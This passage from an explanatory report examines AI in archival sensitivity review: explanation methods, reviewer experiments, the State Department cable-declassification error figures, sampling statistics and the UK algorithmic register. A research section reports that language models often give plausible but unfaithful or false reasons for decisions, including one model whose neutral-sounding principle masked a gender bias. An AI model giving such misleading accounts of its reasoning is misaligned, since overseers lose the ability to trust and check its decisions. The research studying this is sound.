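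The total is −3 + 2.5 + 1.2 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.2, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.55. The classifier therefore marks the memo as sensitive. The table shows what the score would have been without each word.

| Word | Weight | Score without the word | Result without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| informant | +2.5 | 0.09 | not sensitive |
| minister | +1.2 | 0.27 | not sensitive |
| source | +1.0 | 0.31 | not sensitive |
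| canteen | −1.5 | 0.85 | sensitive |

"Informant" counted most, but removing any one of the three words with positive weights would have let the memo pass. An archivist who sees the table can tell that the classifier is wrong, because "source" in this memo refers to the source of a smell. The table also accounts for the whole decision, since this classifier only adds up weights.

An explanation of a decision doesn't show why a word has its weight. "Minister" might have a weight of +1.2 because ministers discuss secrets, or because one cautious reviewer closed a whole series of ministerial files. The archivist would have to look at the training labels to find out.

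Real classifiers also use thousands of words, but a screen has room for perhaps ten. If 400 other words each added 0.005 to the total, together they would add 2, almost as much as "informant", but none would appear on the list.

McDonald and colleagues explain that the Glasgow group chose linear classifiers, which include logistic regression, so that it could trace each prediction to the features behind it. The group can show reviewers which terms in a document most influenced the prediction.

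### LIME and Shapley values

A neural network has no simple list of word weights to show the archivist. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues suggest two methods, LIME and Shapley values, for finding which words influenced its decision. (Their reference for Shapley values leads to Shapely, an unrelated geometry program.) Both methods alter the record and measure the change in its score.

Suppose a network scores a report that mentions an informant and names a village. Either detail alone is fairly safe, but together they could identify him.

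| Words present | Score for "sensitive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "informant" only | 0.25 |
| Village name only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.85 |

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The program makes many copies of the record, each with some words removed at random, and the classifier scores every copy. LIME then finds a short list of word weights whose sums best match those scores, giving more importance to the copies most like the original. These weights form a small linear classifier that approximates the original classifier for this one record. LIME works even on a supplier's secret model, as long as the model returns scores.

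LIME's imitation can be poor because a sum of separate weights cannot represent two details that are dangerous mainly in combination. If LIME gave equal importance to the four versions above, the best fit would have a starting value of −0.09 and weights of 0.475 for "informant" and 0.325 for the village. It would score the full report at 0.71 instead of 0.85, and the version with neither word at −0.09, which is impossible for a probability.

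Because the copies are random, two runs can also produce different lists of words for the same record. Many of the copies are broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, so the network's scores for them may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payment is the score. The Shapley value of word *i* is:

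φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, *n* is the number of words, *S* is a group of words that does not include *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the words in *S* are present. The second bracket is the change in the score from adding *i* to the group. The sum covers every such group, and the first bracket weights the groups so that the result is the average change over all orders in which the words could be added.

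With two words, the first bracket is always ½:

- "informant": ½ (0.25 − 0.05) + ½ (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.475
- village name: ½ (0.10 − 0.05) + ½ (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.325

The values add up to 0.80, which is exactly the difference between the full report's score and the score with neither word. They match the LIME weights above only because there were two words and the four versions counted equally. On longer texts, the two methods usually give different results.

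A reviewer could easily misread these values when deciding what to redact. Removing the village's name would lower the score from 0.85 to 0.25, but its value of 0.325 seems to mean the score would fall only to about 0.53. The reviewer would do better to redact the name and run the classifier again.

Exact Shapley values also take too long to calculate for most records. Twenty words can form more than a million groups, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them. Someone must also choose how to represent a missing word, because deleting it, replacing it with a blank or swapping in another word can each give a different result.

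Neither LIME nor Shapley values show whether a decision was right. If a network learned from overcautious reviewers, these methods would at best identify the words that lead it to make overcautious decisions.

### The reasons language models give

An archivist can ask a language model for its reasons. For the sentence about Mr Haddad, it might write: "Withhold. Identifies a person who gave information to the embassy in confidence." A human reviewer could have written the same thing. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which sounds reasonable to people, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

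Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it.

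The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that its own explanations contain some information that an outsider could not have worked out.

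But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictions made with them were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model swerved into the men.

That example suggests that a neutral-sounding reason can hide a bias, but this was not the usual problem. In a test about predicting people's income, explanations were most often misleading when the two people being compared differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect.

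Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons more like those given for a refusal. Small open models chose among several short profiles to answer a question, then named something that a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of the specific reasons were false because the profile did contain the fact said to be missing. A similar mistake in sensitivity review would be refusing to release a record because of a home address that isn't in it.

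When a model's reason for a decision was true, Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked again. In one case, a model had rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. It chose the film once the profile mentioned the death, but adding an irrelevant sentence made no difference.

For three models choosing among four profiles, adding the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Rastogi found no significant difference for three other models, or when the first three chose among six profiles. In the six-profile test, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the profile the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. Some of the changes may therefore have come from editing the named profile, regardless of what the new sentence said.

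Larger models may give better reasons. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of open models, but no clear trend among commercial ones. The smallest model in that family, Qwen 3 0.6B, gave highly misleading explanations 15% of the time, compared with 7% for the 32B version, which is about 50 times as large. An archive that runs a very small model on its own computers to protect its records may therefore get less reliable reasons.

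*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's answers and explanations can also vary between runs on the same input, and that asking for an explanation can make the answers less accurate. When a department tests a model, it should therefore include the same request for an explanation that it will use in practice.

A written ground for withholding needs two separate checks, one of whether it justifies the refusal and one of whether it reflects how the model reached it. For the first, a reviewer has to find the passage that the model cited and confirm that the exemption covers it. This check matters most to the person who asked for the record, and a refusal that passes it can be justified even if the model reached it in some other way. O'Hara (2020) argues that an explanation cannot be computed, although computed accounts of an AI system are likely to be important inputs to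 one. On this view, the model can draft the ground, but an official has to be able to defend it.

A department looking for bias also needs to know what determined the model's answer. A model might close files on Lebanese shopkeepers more often than other files and give a plausible privacy reason each time. Staff could test this by changing the shopkeepers' nationality in a copy of the file, or by removing the passage the model cited, and then asking again. If the model still closes the file without that passage, either the file contains something else sensitive or the stated reason was not the whole reason.

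### When the explanation reveals the secret

If a department refuses to release a report and explains that the words "informant" and "Haddad" gave the report a high score, the department has named the informant. McDonald and colleagues discuss such conflicts under the five headings abbreviated as FACTS in their title: fairness, accountability, confidentiality, transparency and safety.

Fairness concerns bias against ethnic groups, as described earlier. Accountability matters because the law holds departments responsible for what they release and withhold, so they need to be able to identify the steps that led to each prediction. Transparency means that reviewers and departments can understand those predictions. McDonald and colleagues wanted more research on which types of explanation help reviewers most.

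Confidentiality covers the reviewers as well as the people in the records. A system that learns from reviewers has to log what they do, and an internal audit could trace a bias in the software to one person's decisions. McDonald and colleagues want reviewers to have some assurance that their employer will not use the logs against them.

The safety risk is deliberate misuse of the classifier. Reviewers will always release some sensitive documents by mistake, and a blackmailer with a copy of the classifier could run it on public archives to find them.

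Governments may have a legal duty to publish details of how they review records, but those details could expose sensitive information that a classification model has retained from its training data. For example, if a published list of word weights gives a rare surname +3 towards closure, readers can guess that the family appears in closed files.

A department could reduce the risk by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The reviewer, who can already see the record, would get the exact words that raised the score. The requester would get the exemption and a general description of the harm, such as "would identify a person who gave information in confidence". The archive would keep the full explanation closed for as long as the record itself, so a historian could eventually read both. Even the general description can reveal too much if the file's public title names only one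 person.

### Experiments with reviewers

Showing that an explanation improves a reviewer's decisions is harder than showing that it is faithful. *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) reports an experiment with eight people who had a background in politics or international relations. After an hour's training, each person reviewed three batches of 20 real government documents, with five sensitive documents in each batch.

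The reviewers had no help with one batch. They saw predictions with the error rates of a typical classifier for another, and predictions that were always right for the third. The researchers prepared both sets from experts' judgements. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Help for reviewers | Sensitive documents found | Harmless documents cleared | Balanced accuracy | Words reviewed per minute |
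|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 68% | 50% | 151 |
| Typical predictions | 58% | 80% | 69% | 260 |
| Perfect predictions | 85% | 77% | about 80% | 244 |

At these speeds, a 500-word document would take about three minutes and 20 seconds without help and under two minutes with typical predictions. Experienced staff would probably see a smaller improvement in accuracy than these reviewers, who did no better than guessing without help. The typical predictions alone correctly classified about 60% of the sensitive documents and 80% of the harmless ones. The reviewers achieved almost exactly the same accuracy when using them, so on average they added nothing to the software's accuracy, which is a reason to worry about automation bias.

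Reviewers worked faster and more accurately with a prediction and a confidence score on the screen, even though the software gave no reasons for the prediction. They had to highlight the sensitive passages themselves and write a short comment. They did not agree significantly more often with predictions that had high confidence scores than with those that had low scores.

Grouping related documents is another way to give reviewers context. In *Identifying Latent Relationship Information in Documents for Efficient and Effective Sensitivity Review*, Narvala (2024) recruited 42 people to review 40 short passages from government documents, half in random order and half grouped by topic. They worked 9% to 16% faster on the grouped passages, depending on the clustering method, with no significant change in accuracy. About 85% preferred the grouped passages.

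Each group of passages came with keywords, such as "iraq", "turkey" and "israel", as a simple explanation of what the passages had in common. Participants gave the keywords middling ratings for usefulness.

In another of Narvala's experiments, reviewers worked faster and more accurately when they read documents as threads, which follow one event or discussion chronologically. This makes sense for sensitivity review, because a reviewer who reads the letter about "the pharmacist" just before the one that names the village is more likely to notice that together they could identify the person.

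None of these experiments tested whether highlighted words or written reasons help. Baron and colleagues thought their classifiers were good enough to highlight most of the text that the deliberative process privilege covers, but left a study with freedom of information reviewers for later. In other fields, researchers have found that some popular explanation methods do not help the people who use them.

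An archive could run the missing test by giving one group of reviewers predictions alone and another group the same predictions with highlighted words. The archive should include plenty of wrong predictions and count how many each group catches. If the highlights made reviewers faster but caused them to miss sensitive passages elsewhere in the document, the archive would be better off without the highlights.

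The test matters partly because people often recommend explanations to build trust. *Applying AI to digital archives* (Jaillant and Rees, 2022) reports interviews with 30 government professionals, archivists, historians, digital humanists and computer scientists, and found that mistrust of technology was one barrier to using AI on archives. Jaillant and Rees recommend explainable tools that these groups develop together, but do not want unquestioning trust. If a fluent explanation persuades an archivist to accept a wrong suggestion, it increases trust but makes the result worse.

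### Explanations as records

An explanation of a government decision is also evidence of what the government did, which makes it a record. *Working in contexts for which transparency is important* (Bunn, 2020) describes explainable AI as both disrupting how recordkeepers think and giving them new kinds of record to create and manage. Mooradian (2019) defines an AI record as one that is sufficient to document an AI system's action and make it intelligible. A log entry that gives only "file 4471, sensitive, 0.85" documents the decision without making it intelligible.

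Archivists have begun to use "paradata" for documentation of the process that produced a record or description. For Mrs Okafor's letter of 1931, the metadata would include her name, the date and the subject "Fisheries". The paradata would include the name and version of the program that transcribed her handwriting, the collection it was trained on, and a note that an archivist had corrected "Okater" to "Okafor". A descendant who saw that note would know to try other spellings when searching for the rest of the family.

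In *Positioning paradata*, Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023) apply the concept of paradata to AI in archives. They argue that AI introduces an unfamiliar, nonhuman kind of agency and that archivists need new concepts to document it. In *Navigating Accountability*, Huvila and Mooradian use paradata to examine the documentation that published rules and guidance require for AI systems.

Explanations may also end up in several places. *A discussion frame for explaining records that are based on algorithmic output* (2019) considers which kinds of record can hold them. In sensitivity review, the list of word weights might be in the system's technical documentation, while the reason for one refusal is in the department's correspondence with the requester. A historian would need both, so the archive has to select both and link them.

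Archives often have only one chance to create a record-level explanation. LIME and Shapley explanations are calculated from the text of the record, so nobody can produce them after the department has deleted it. A language model may give a different reason if it is asked again later, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then. A department therefore has to save the explanation when it makes the decision, along with the rest of the audit trail.

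### Human decisions were often unexplained too

It would be unreasonable to reject software for lacking explanations that people never gave. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues concede that human selection may be as hard to understand as an algorithm, because people have to interpret policies and archivists cannot always ask them why they chose a record. The Cabinet Office often did not record why it had destroyed paper files. In sensitivity review, departments commonly rely on one expert's judgement of each document, even though pairs of experts who judged the same 150 documents in an earlier Glasgow study agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.55).

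A faulty model can repeat one mistake across millions of files, whereas a careless clerk affected only the files she handled. But departments can also find out more about a model's decisions than they could about a clerk's. Staff can test a classifier on the same memo with and without the word "minister", and run that test thousands of times in an afternoon. The test doesn't work on a human reviewer, because she can't be expected to forget the first version.

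A department should demand more explanation for decisions where a mistake would do more harm. An index term hardly needs a written reason, because an archivist can replace a wrong one. A refusal needs a reason that an official has checked against the record. Before deleting files, the department should save the words or rules behind each decision and have someone read a sample of these explanations.

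## Thresholds, sample checks and human reviewers

Reading a sample of explanations can show why a classifier makes mistakes, but a department also needs to know how many it makes. The US State Department has published unusually detailed error figures for its project to declassify old diplomatic cables.

### The test on cables from 1997

Before the State Department's pilot project, about six people reviewed cables all year, according to *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption*, a FedScoop article by three department officials. The reviewers opened cables one at a time and clicked either to release them or to exempt them from declassification. They began with the cables most likely to need protection, and in most years they could not finish the 112,000 to 133,000 that were due.

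In October 2022, five data scientists began training a classifier on reviewers' 2020 and 2021 decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. Eric Stein, who proposed the project, told the Office of Government Information Services committee that the classifier's first versions were only 50% to 60% accurate. Faults in the data, not the content of the cables, caused some of the strange results. By January 2023, the team had results for 78,023 cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed.

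The classifier gives each cable a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cables that resemble the exempted ones. In the 1997 test, it released cables with scores up to 0.01, exempted those with scores of at least 0.90, and left the rest for human reviewers. The threshold for release was therefore much stricter than the one for exemption. The results come from the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023). The split between exempt and non-exempt cables among those left for reviewers is calculated from its statement that 3.47% of the whole set was exempt.

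| Classifier's decision | Cables | Reviewers had released | Reviewers had exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Unsure | 28,433 | about 26,790 | about 1,640 |
| Exempt | 883 | 164 | 719 |
| Total | 78,023 | about 75,320 | about 2,710 |

### What 97–99% agreement means

The project became known for a different figure, the 97% to 99% agreement between the model and human reviewers that FedScoop reported in *How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records*, part of a series underwritten by Microsoft.

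A program that released every cable without reading it would have matched the human reviewers' decisions 96.53% of the time. The department gives this baseline on the same slide as its own result, 98.97%. Stein told the committee that reviewers typically release 98% to 99% of cables, so in other years the baseline may be higher and releasing everything could roughly equal the department's result.

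The 98.97% figure also excludes the cables the classifier was unsure about, which were harder to classify. About 5.8% of them were exempt, compared with 2.1% of the cables the classifier decided. A fair comparison therefore uses the same 49,590 cables for both methods.

| Method | Cables decided | Agreement with reviewers | Exempt cables released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 78,023 | 96.53% | about 2,710 |
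| Release everything the classifier decided | 49,590 | 97.85% | 1,065 |
| Follow the classifier's decisions | 49,590 | 98.97% | 346 |

On those cables, the classifier cut the number of disagreements from 1,065 to 510, which raised agreement by only about one percentage point. It also saved people from reading nearly two-thirds of the cables.

The classifier released 13% of the exempt cables, and this share is the more useful figure. Of about 2,710 exempt cables, it released 346, exempted 719 and passed about 1,640 to human reviewers.

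In *Perspectives on History* (2023), Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review programme, described the classifier as overprotective by design because only 81.43% of its exemptions were correct, compared with 99.29% of its releases. But it released 48,707 cables and withheld only 883, so it wrongly released more than twice as many as it wrongly withheld.

Stehle and colleagues explain that the team chose its thresholds using a test error rate of 1%. Because that limit covers both kinds of error, the classifier could have met it while releasing nearly a fifth of the exempt cables (495). A department worried about secrets should also limit the share of exempt cables the software may release.

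### The first live review

In 2023 the department ran the classifier on 121,536 cables from 1998 that no one had reviewed. It scored them all in about 20 minutes. Reviewers then checked some of its decisions, the data scientists retrained it on the results, and reviewers checked a second set of decisions.

| | First predictions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share released by the classifier | 60% | 91% |
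| Share exempted | 1% | 1% |
| Share left unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Releases that people checked | 1,587 | 2,037 |
| Agreement on those releases | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Exemptions that people checked | 1,427 | 405 |
| Agreement on those exemptions | 86.9% | 58.1% |

Stehle and colleagues describe the first check as a 2.5% random sample, which seems slightly inaccurate based on the counts. Reviewers checked all 1,427 exemptions and 1,587 of the 72,891 releases (2.2%). Together, these 3,014 checks equal 2.5% of the year's cables.

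The department accepted the classifier's decision to release 80% of the cables. Human reviewers released another 18% and exempted 2%. Officials say humans always have a role in the process, and reviewers did check every exemption. But the department declassified about 97,000 cables based mainly on a sample.

In the second check, reviewers disagreed with about ten of the 2,037 releases, or 0.5%. At that rate, they would have exempted about 480 of the 97,000 cables the classifier released, though chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 230 and 880 (a 95% confidence interval). People exempted about 2,400 cables that year, so the classifier probably released around one in six of the cables that reviewers would have withheld.

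In its own summary, the department put accuracy at 99%, plus or minus one percentage point. It would have got 98% agreement, the bottom of that range, by releasing everything.

The 98% figure that the department released also covers only the department's own secrets. Stein said the model was not very good at identifying cables that another agency has to review, because it had far fewer examples of them.

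Baron, who was on the committee, asked Stein what would happen at larger scale, since a system that is 98% accurate makes 20,000 errors in a million documents. Stein replied that people make mistakes too, and asked whether the department should release nothing instead. The 25-year rule makes that impossible, so the realistic alternative is a small team that does not review every cable. 480 mistakes may be an improvement on that, but the department has no comparable figure for the years before it used the classifier.

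The State Department said that AI had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification and FOIA* (2024) repeats the figure. The total probably includes the more than 300,000 older cables that the team used for training and testing, because live reviews cannot account for all of it. There were about 120,000 cables from 1998, and officials expected around 100,000 from 1999.

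The State Department's latest account, its *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (March 2025), describes using machine learning on the 1999 cables during 2024 but gives no error rate. It still calls the work a pilot, although Charlston wrote that it had stopped being one in January 2023. The department was exploring the same method for other records, which will be harder because emails lack the standard headers and subject tags of cables and can have any type of attachment. Bergin, in *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*, has asked the department for its safety assessments and internal audits of these systems.

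### When reviewers are wrong

All the figures so far measure agreement between the classifier and people. Stein acknowledged that the team had assumed the old reviews were perfect, "which is of course a risk because nothing's perfect". The test therefore cannot detect careless releases or excessive caution that the classifier learned from those reviews.

Disagreement between reviewers and the software is equally hard to interpret. In the second check of the 1998 cables, reviewers rejected about 170 of the 405 exemptions they examined, though the department had expected them to reject about 60. The department traced the gap to a misinterpretation of the declassification guidance and resolved it by going over the policy with the reviewers. Some of the 170 rejections were therefore apparently due to human mistakes rather than software errors.

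The misinterpretation may also have affected the classifier, because the team had retrained it on reviewers' answers from the first check. If any of those answers rested on the same misinterpretation, the classifier would have learned it.

A department needs an independent reference to find out whether the classifier or the reviewer is right. It could give the same cables to two reviewers who cannot see each other's answers or the classifier's, and ask a senior expert to settle the differences. This is expensive, but a few hundred cables would be enough to estimate how often reviewers contradict each other. If they disagree on 2% of cables, a claim that the software is 99% accurate means little.

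### How many records to check

The British government's guide for departments, *AI Insights*, recommends choosing acceptable error rates before developing a tool, so that later tests are objective. In one example, no more than 1% of the files marked as worthless may be valuable. Staff should then check 10% of the items or, in a very large collection, 1,000 chosen at random. If the tool fails, the team should go back to developing it.

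Suppose staff check 1,000 of the files that a tool has marked for deletion and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is:

(1 − *p*)^1000

If a department checks a random sample of about 1,000 records marked for deletion and finds none of value, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.3%. In 1.5 million deletions, roughly the number the Cabinet Office had made, that still allows for 4,500 valuable records. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of records checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate.

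| Mistakes found in 1,000 checks | Highest likely error rate (95% confidence) | Valuable records that 1.5 million deletions could include |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 7,100 |
| 4 | 0.91% | about 13,700 |
| 10 | 1.7% | about 25,000 |

A department that wants to be 95% confident of meeting the 1% benchmark can accept at most four mistakes in a sample of 1,000. If it finds nine, the true error rate could easily be above 1%, even though the observed rate is 0.9%.

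Staff should also draw the 1,000 files from those marked for deletion, and a separate sample from those the tool would keep. The guide suggests checking the model's judgements across the collection, but if the tool marks 30% of the files for deletion, as the Cabinet Office's did, a random 1,000 will include only about 300 of them. If staff find no files wrongly marked for deletion among those 300, the rate of wrongful deletions is probably below 1%, which could still mean losing almost 15,000 valuable records in 1.5 million deletions.

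The 10% rule requires a huge amount of checking in a large collection and too little in a small one. Checking 10% of 1.5 million files would take one person 2,500 hours at a minute each. In a collection of 500 shared folders, 10% is only 50, and even if all 50 decisions were right, up to 27 of the 500 could still be wrong. Confidence depends mostly on how many items staff check, and very little on the percentage of the collection checked.

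Repeated testing can let a bad tool through. If a tool's true error rate is exactly 1%, it has about a 3% chance of making four or fewer mistakes in 1,000 checks. If the team makes changes that don't help and tests it five times on new samples, the chance of at least one pass is about 14%. The guide tells departments to keep their evaluation results, which would let an auditor see the failed tests as well as the one that passed.

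These calculations also assume that the person checking notices every mistake. If she notices only half, finding none in 1,000 is compatible with an error rate of 0.6%, or 9,000 valuable records.

### Rare categories and small groups

A sample large enough to estimate the error rate across a whole collection can still miss a serious error in one part of it. Suppose 1,500 of the 1.5 million files marked for deletion are the only records of a small tribunal, and the department should keep them all. A random sample of 1,000 files would include one of them on average and would have a 37% chance of including none.

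The total error rate would not reveal the loss either. If the tool were also wrong about 0.2% of the other files, errors would make up 0.3% of the deletions in total. The tool would meet the 1% benchmark even though it had destroyed every record of the tribunal.

The remedy is stratified sampling, which means dividing the records into groups, such as offices, subjects or languages, and taking a separate random sample from each. A check of even 20 tribunal files would have exposed the problem. To estimate the error rate for the whole collection, staff multiply each group's rate by its share of the records and add the results. Simply pooling the samples would give small groups too much weight.

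Checking separate samples need not take long. In Archives New Zealand's trial, the software found iwi names in 51 of 1,277 documents. A random 10% check would have included about five of those 51, and checking all 51 would take less time than the random check. Reviewers would still need to sample the documents in which the software found no names, to look for any it had missed.

Comparing error rates between groups requires checking more records than finding a large failure does. If the true error rate is 1% for one group and 3% for another, staff would need about 770 records from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a community has only 200 records, a person should read them all.

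### Calibration and the Brier score

A threshold also relies on the classifier being well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is, about 20% of the cables it scores at 0.20 will turn out to be exempt.

The State Department's 1997 results allow a rough test of whether the classifier's scores were well calibrated probabilities. If they were, fewer than 1% of the cables scored at 0.01 or lower should have been exempt, and the actual share was 0.71%. At least 90% of the 883 cables scored at 0.90 or higher should have been exempt, but only 81% were. At most 88 of those 883 decisions should have been wrong, and 164 were. The classifier was overconfident about exemptions, so it was sensible to have people check them all.

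The usual measure of a model's probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of records, *pᵢ* is the score for record *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the record is exempt and 0 if it is not. A perfect classifier has a Brier score of 0. Suppose a classifier gives two releasable cables scores of 0.01 and 0.30 and one exempt cable a score of 0.90. The squared errors are 0.0001, 0.09 and 0.01, and the Brier score is their average, 0.033. Confident mistakes raise the Brier score far more than hesitant ones. If the first cable were exempt, its squared error would be 0.98 and the Brier score would be 0.36.

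A low Brier score can mislead in the same way as high accuracy. A program that gave every 1997 cable a score of 0.0347, the share that was exempt, would have a Brier score of 0.0335 and be perfectly calibrated overall, but it could not tell exempt cables from the rest. It is fairer to measure how much a classifier improves on this baseline. A classifier with a Brier score of 0.025 would be about 25% better than the baseline.

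A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular group. Suppose it gives 1,000 cables a score of 0.10 and 100 of them are exempt, as predicted. Those 100 could include 40 of the 800 cables about Europe (5%) and 60 of the 200 about Africa (30%). A single threshold would then release African informants' names far more often than European ones. Staff should therefore check calibration separately for each large group and repeat the check each year, because the topics in the cables and the reasons for protecting them change.

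### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The most direct evidence of it in sensitivity review comes from the Glasgow experiment described earlier, in which reviewers using typical predictions were no more accurate than the predictions alone.

When every prediction was correct, the reviewers still rejected about one in five, so they were not simply obeying the software. The problem was that they were poor at choosing which predictions to reject. A well calibrated score could help with that choice, but these reviewers seemed to take little notice of the scores they saw.

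The experiment was small, and experienced staff might resist bad suggestions better, or they might become less careful after months of seeing good ones.

The State Department's checks provide some indirect evidence. Based on the 1997 test, the department expected reviewers to disagree with 0.7% of the first batch of releases, or about 11 of the 1,587. They disagreed with only one or two. If the true rate had been 0.7%, the chance of so few disagreements would have been about 1 in 1,000. The department can reasonably hope that the classifier did better on the 1998 cables, but reviewers who trusted its suggestions too much would have produced the same result.

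Reviewers rejected 42% of the exemptions in the second check, which is evidence that they did not blindly trust the machine. However, exemptions are a small group that officials already expected to contain errors. A reviewer checking releases has much less reason to stay alert. At the rate found in the second check, about one cable in 200 would need protection, so a reviewer who approved every release without reading it would still be right 99.5% of the time.

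The department loaded the classifier's predictions into the software its reviewers use. It does not explain in its accounts whether reviewers could see the predictions during the checks. Hiding them would be an easy way to prevent reviewers from deferring to the classifier.

A department could also measure what share of mistakes its reviewers catch by adding cables that experts have already found exempt and labelling them "release". If it adds 50 and the reviewers catch 30, they are noticing 60% of the mistakes, so the true error rate among the real cables is probably about 0.8% rather than the 0.5% they found. For the 1998 review, that would raise the estimate of wrongly released cables from 480 to 800.

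*AI Insights* recommends "meaningful human control", which includes deciding who checks the software and at what stage. For old files, it regards records managers as the only practical choice, with advice from current experts in the subject. For live email, it also suggests that if users leave a filter for trivial messages switched on, the filter might be mostly right. This is weaker evidence, because many people never change a default setting, and somebody who never opens the tab for filtered messages will not notice an important one there.

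### Errors by ethnic group, language or community

No public body appears to have published an audit measuring a working records system's errors by ethnic group, language or community. The closest evidence comes from the tests of name detectors described earlier, none of which used government records. The State Department's published checks separate errors only by whether the classifier released or exempted the cable. *AI Insights* tells departments to consider fairness, bias and discrimination, but its suggested benchmarks and samples apply to a collection as a whole.

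One practical reason is that most records do not state anyone's ethnicity, and guessing it from names would introduce new mistakes and create sensitive data about the people concerned. Checking by language is easier because software can identify the language of most documents, and staff can then check a sample in each language. For communities, an archive could ask for lists of associated places, families and organisations and use them to choose records to check.

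The State Department could start checking its classifier for bias by country without reading more cables. Its reviewers have already rejected about 190 of the first 1,427 exemptions for 1998. Using the cables' standard headers and subject tags, staff could count how many of the rejected exemptions concerned each country and compare this with the total number of cables about that country. If the classifier wrongly exempted 2% of the cables about Lebanon and 0.1% of those about Belgium, the department would know where to look for bias. Counting wrongful releases by country would require new samples, because the two checks of releases found only about a dozen mistakes in total, too few to divide among more than 100 countries.

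## Public registers, legal duties and the record of the machine's own decisions

A historian of Lebanon could not run that check herself, because only the State Department knows which exemptions its reviewers rejected. She can read what a public body has published about its software, or request more under freedom of information law. If a record is about her, she may also have rights under data protection law. None of these will help her if nobody recorded what the software did.

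### The British register

The UK government publishes a register of the algorithms that public bodies use. For each tool, a body fills in a standard form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the form is mandatory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. A December 2024 government policy includes non-ministerial departments, such as The National Archives, in this requirement. Councils and other public bodies can choose whether to take part.

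The duty comes from government policy, not an Act of Parliament, so a member of the public has no statutory right to an entry. Officials have more leverage because departments must now comply with the standard under the government's technology spending rules, as PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported.

The register started slowly. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* (undated) counted 59 systems. In May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reported 36 new entries over a few months, 26 of them from central government.

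Under the guidance to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a tool needs an entry only if it significantly influences a decision with a public effect or interacts directly with the public. Software that converts handwriting to text "as part of an archiving process" is one of the guidance's examples of a tool that would probably not need an entry. The same software could need one if a department used it to read paper application forms, because an applicant with unusual handwriting might lose out. The more recent *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* keeps both tests.

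This distinction works better for one letter than for a whole archive. If software transcribes "Okafor" as "Okater", nobody has refused the descendant access, but she cannot find a letter she has a right to read. An archive that transcribes millions of pages affects many such searches. It may publish a register entry voluntarily, but it doesn't have to. The case for covering sensitivity review software is stronger, because its suggestions influence whether the public can see a record at all.

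### What the Cabinet Office disclosed

The form begins with a short description for the general public, followed by technical sections for journalists, campaigners and other specialists. The UK government estimates that the form takes three to five hours to complete once a team has the information. Departments can leave out details that would harm, for example, law enforcement or a supplier's commercial interests.

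The Cabinet Office has completed the form for the word-list tool that it uses to choose files for deletion.

| Part of the form | What the Cabinet Office published | What a reader still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and supplier | The job title of the official responsible, the supplier's name and the type of contract | The price |
| Method | The scoring method and the rules for each type of file | The full word list, the weights and the cut-off score |
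| Human review | Staff check a report of proposed deletions, and the departmental record officer approves it by email | How often staff overruled the tool |
| Performance | An error limit and an overall test result | Errors by subject, or the share of valuable files lost |
| Data | The details that the tool extracts, such as file titles and folder paths | The names of the collections |
| Impact assessment | A summary that rates the remaining risk as low | The full assessment |

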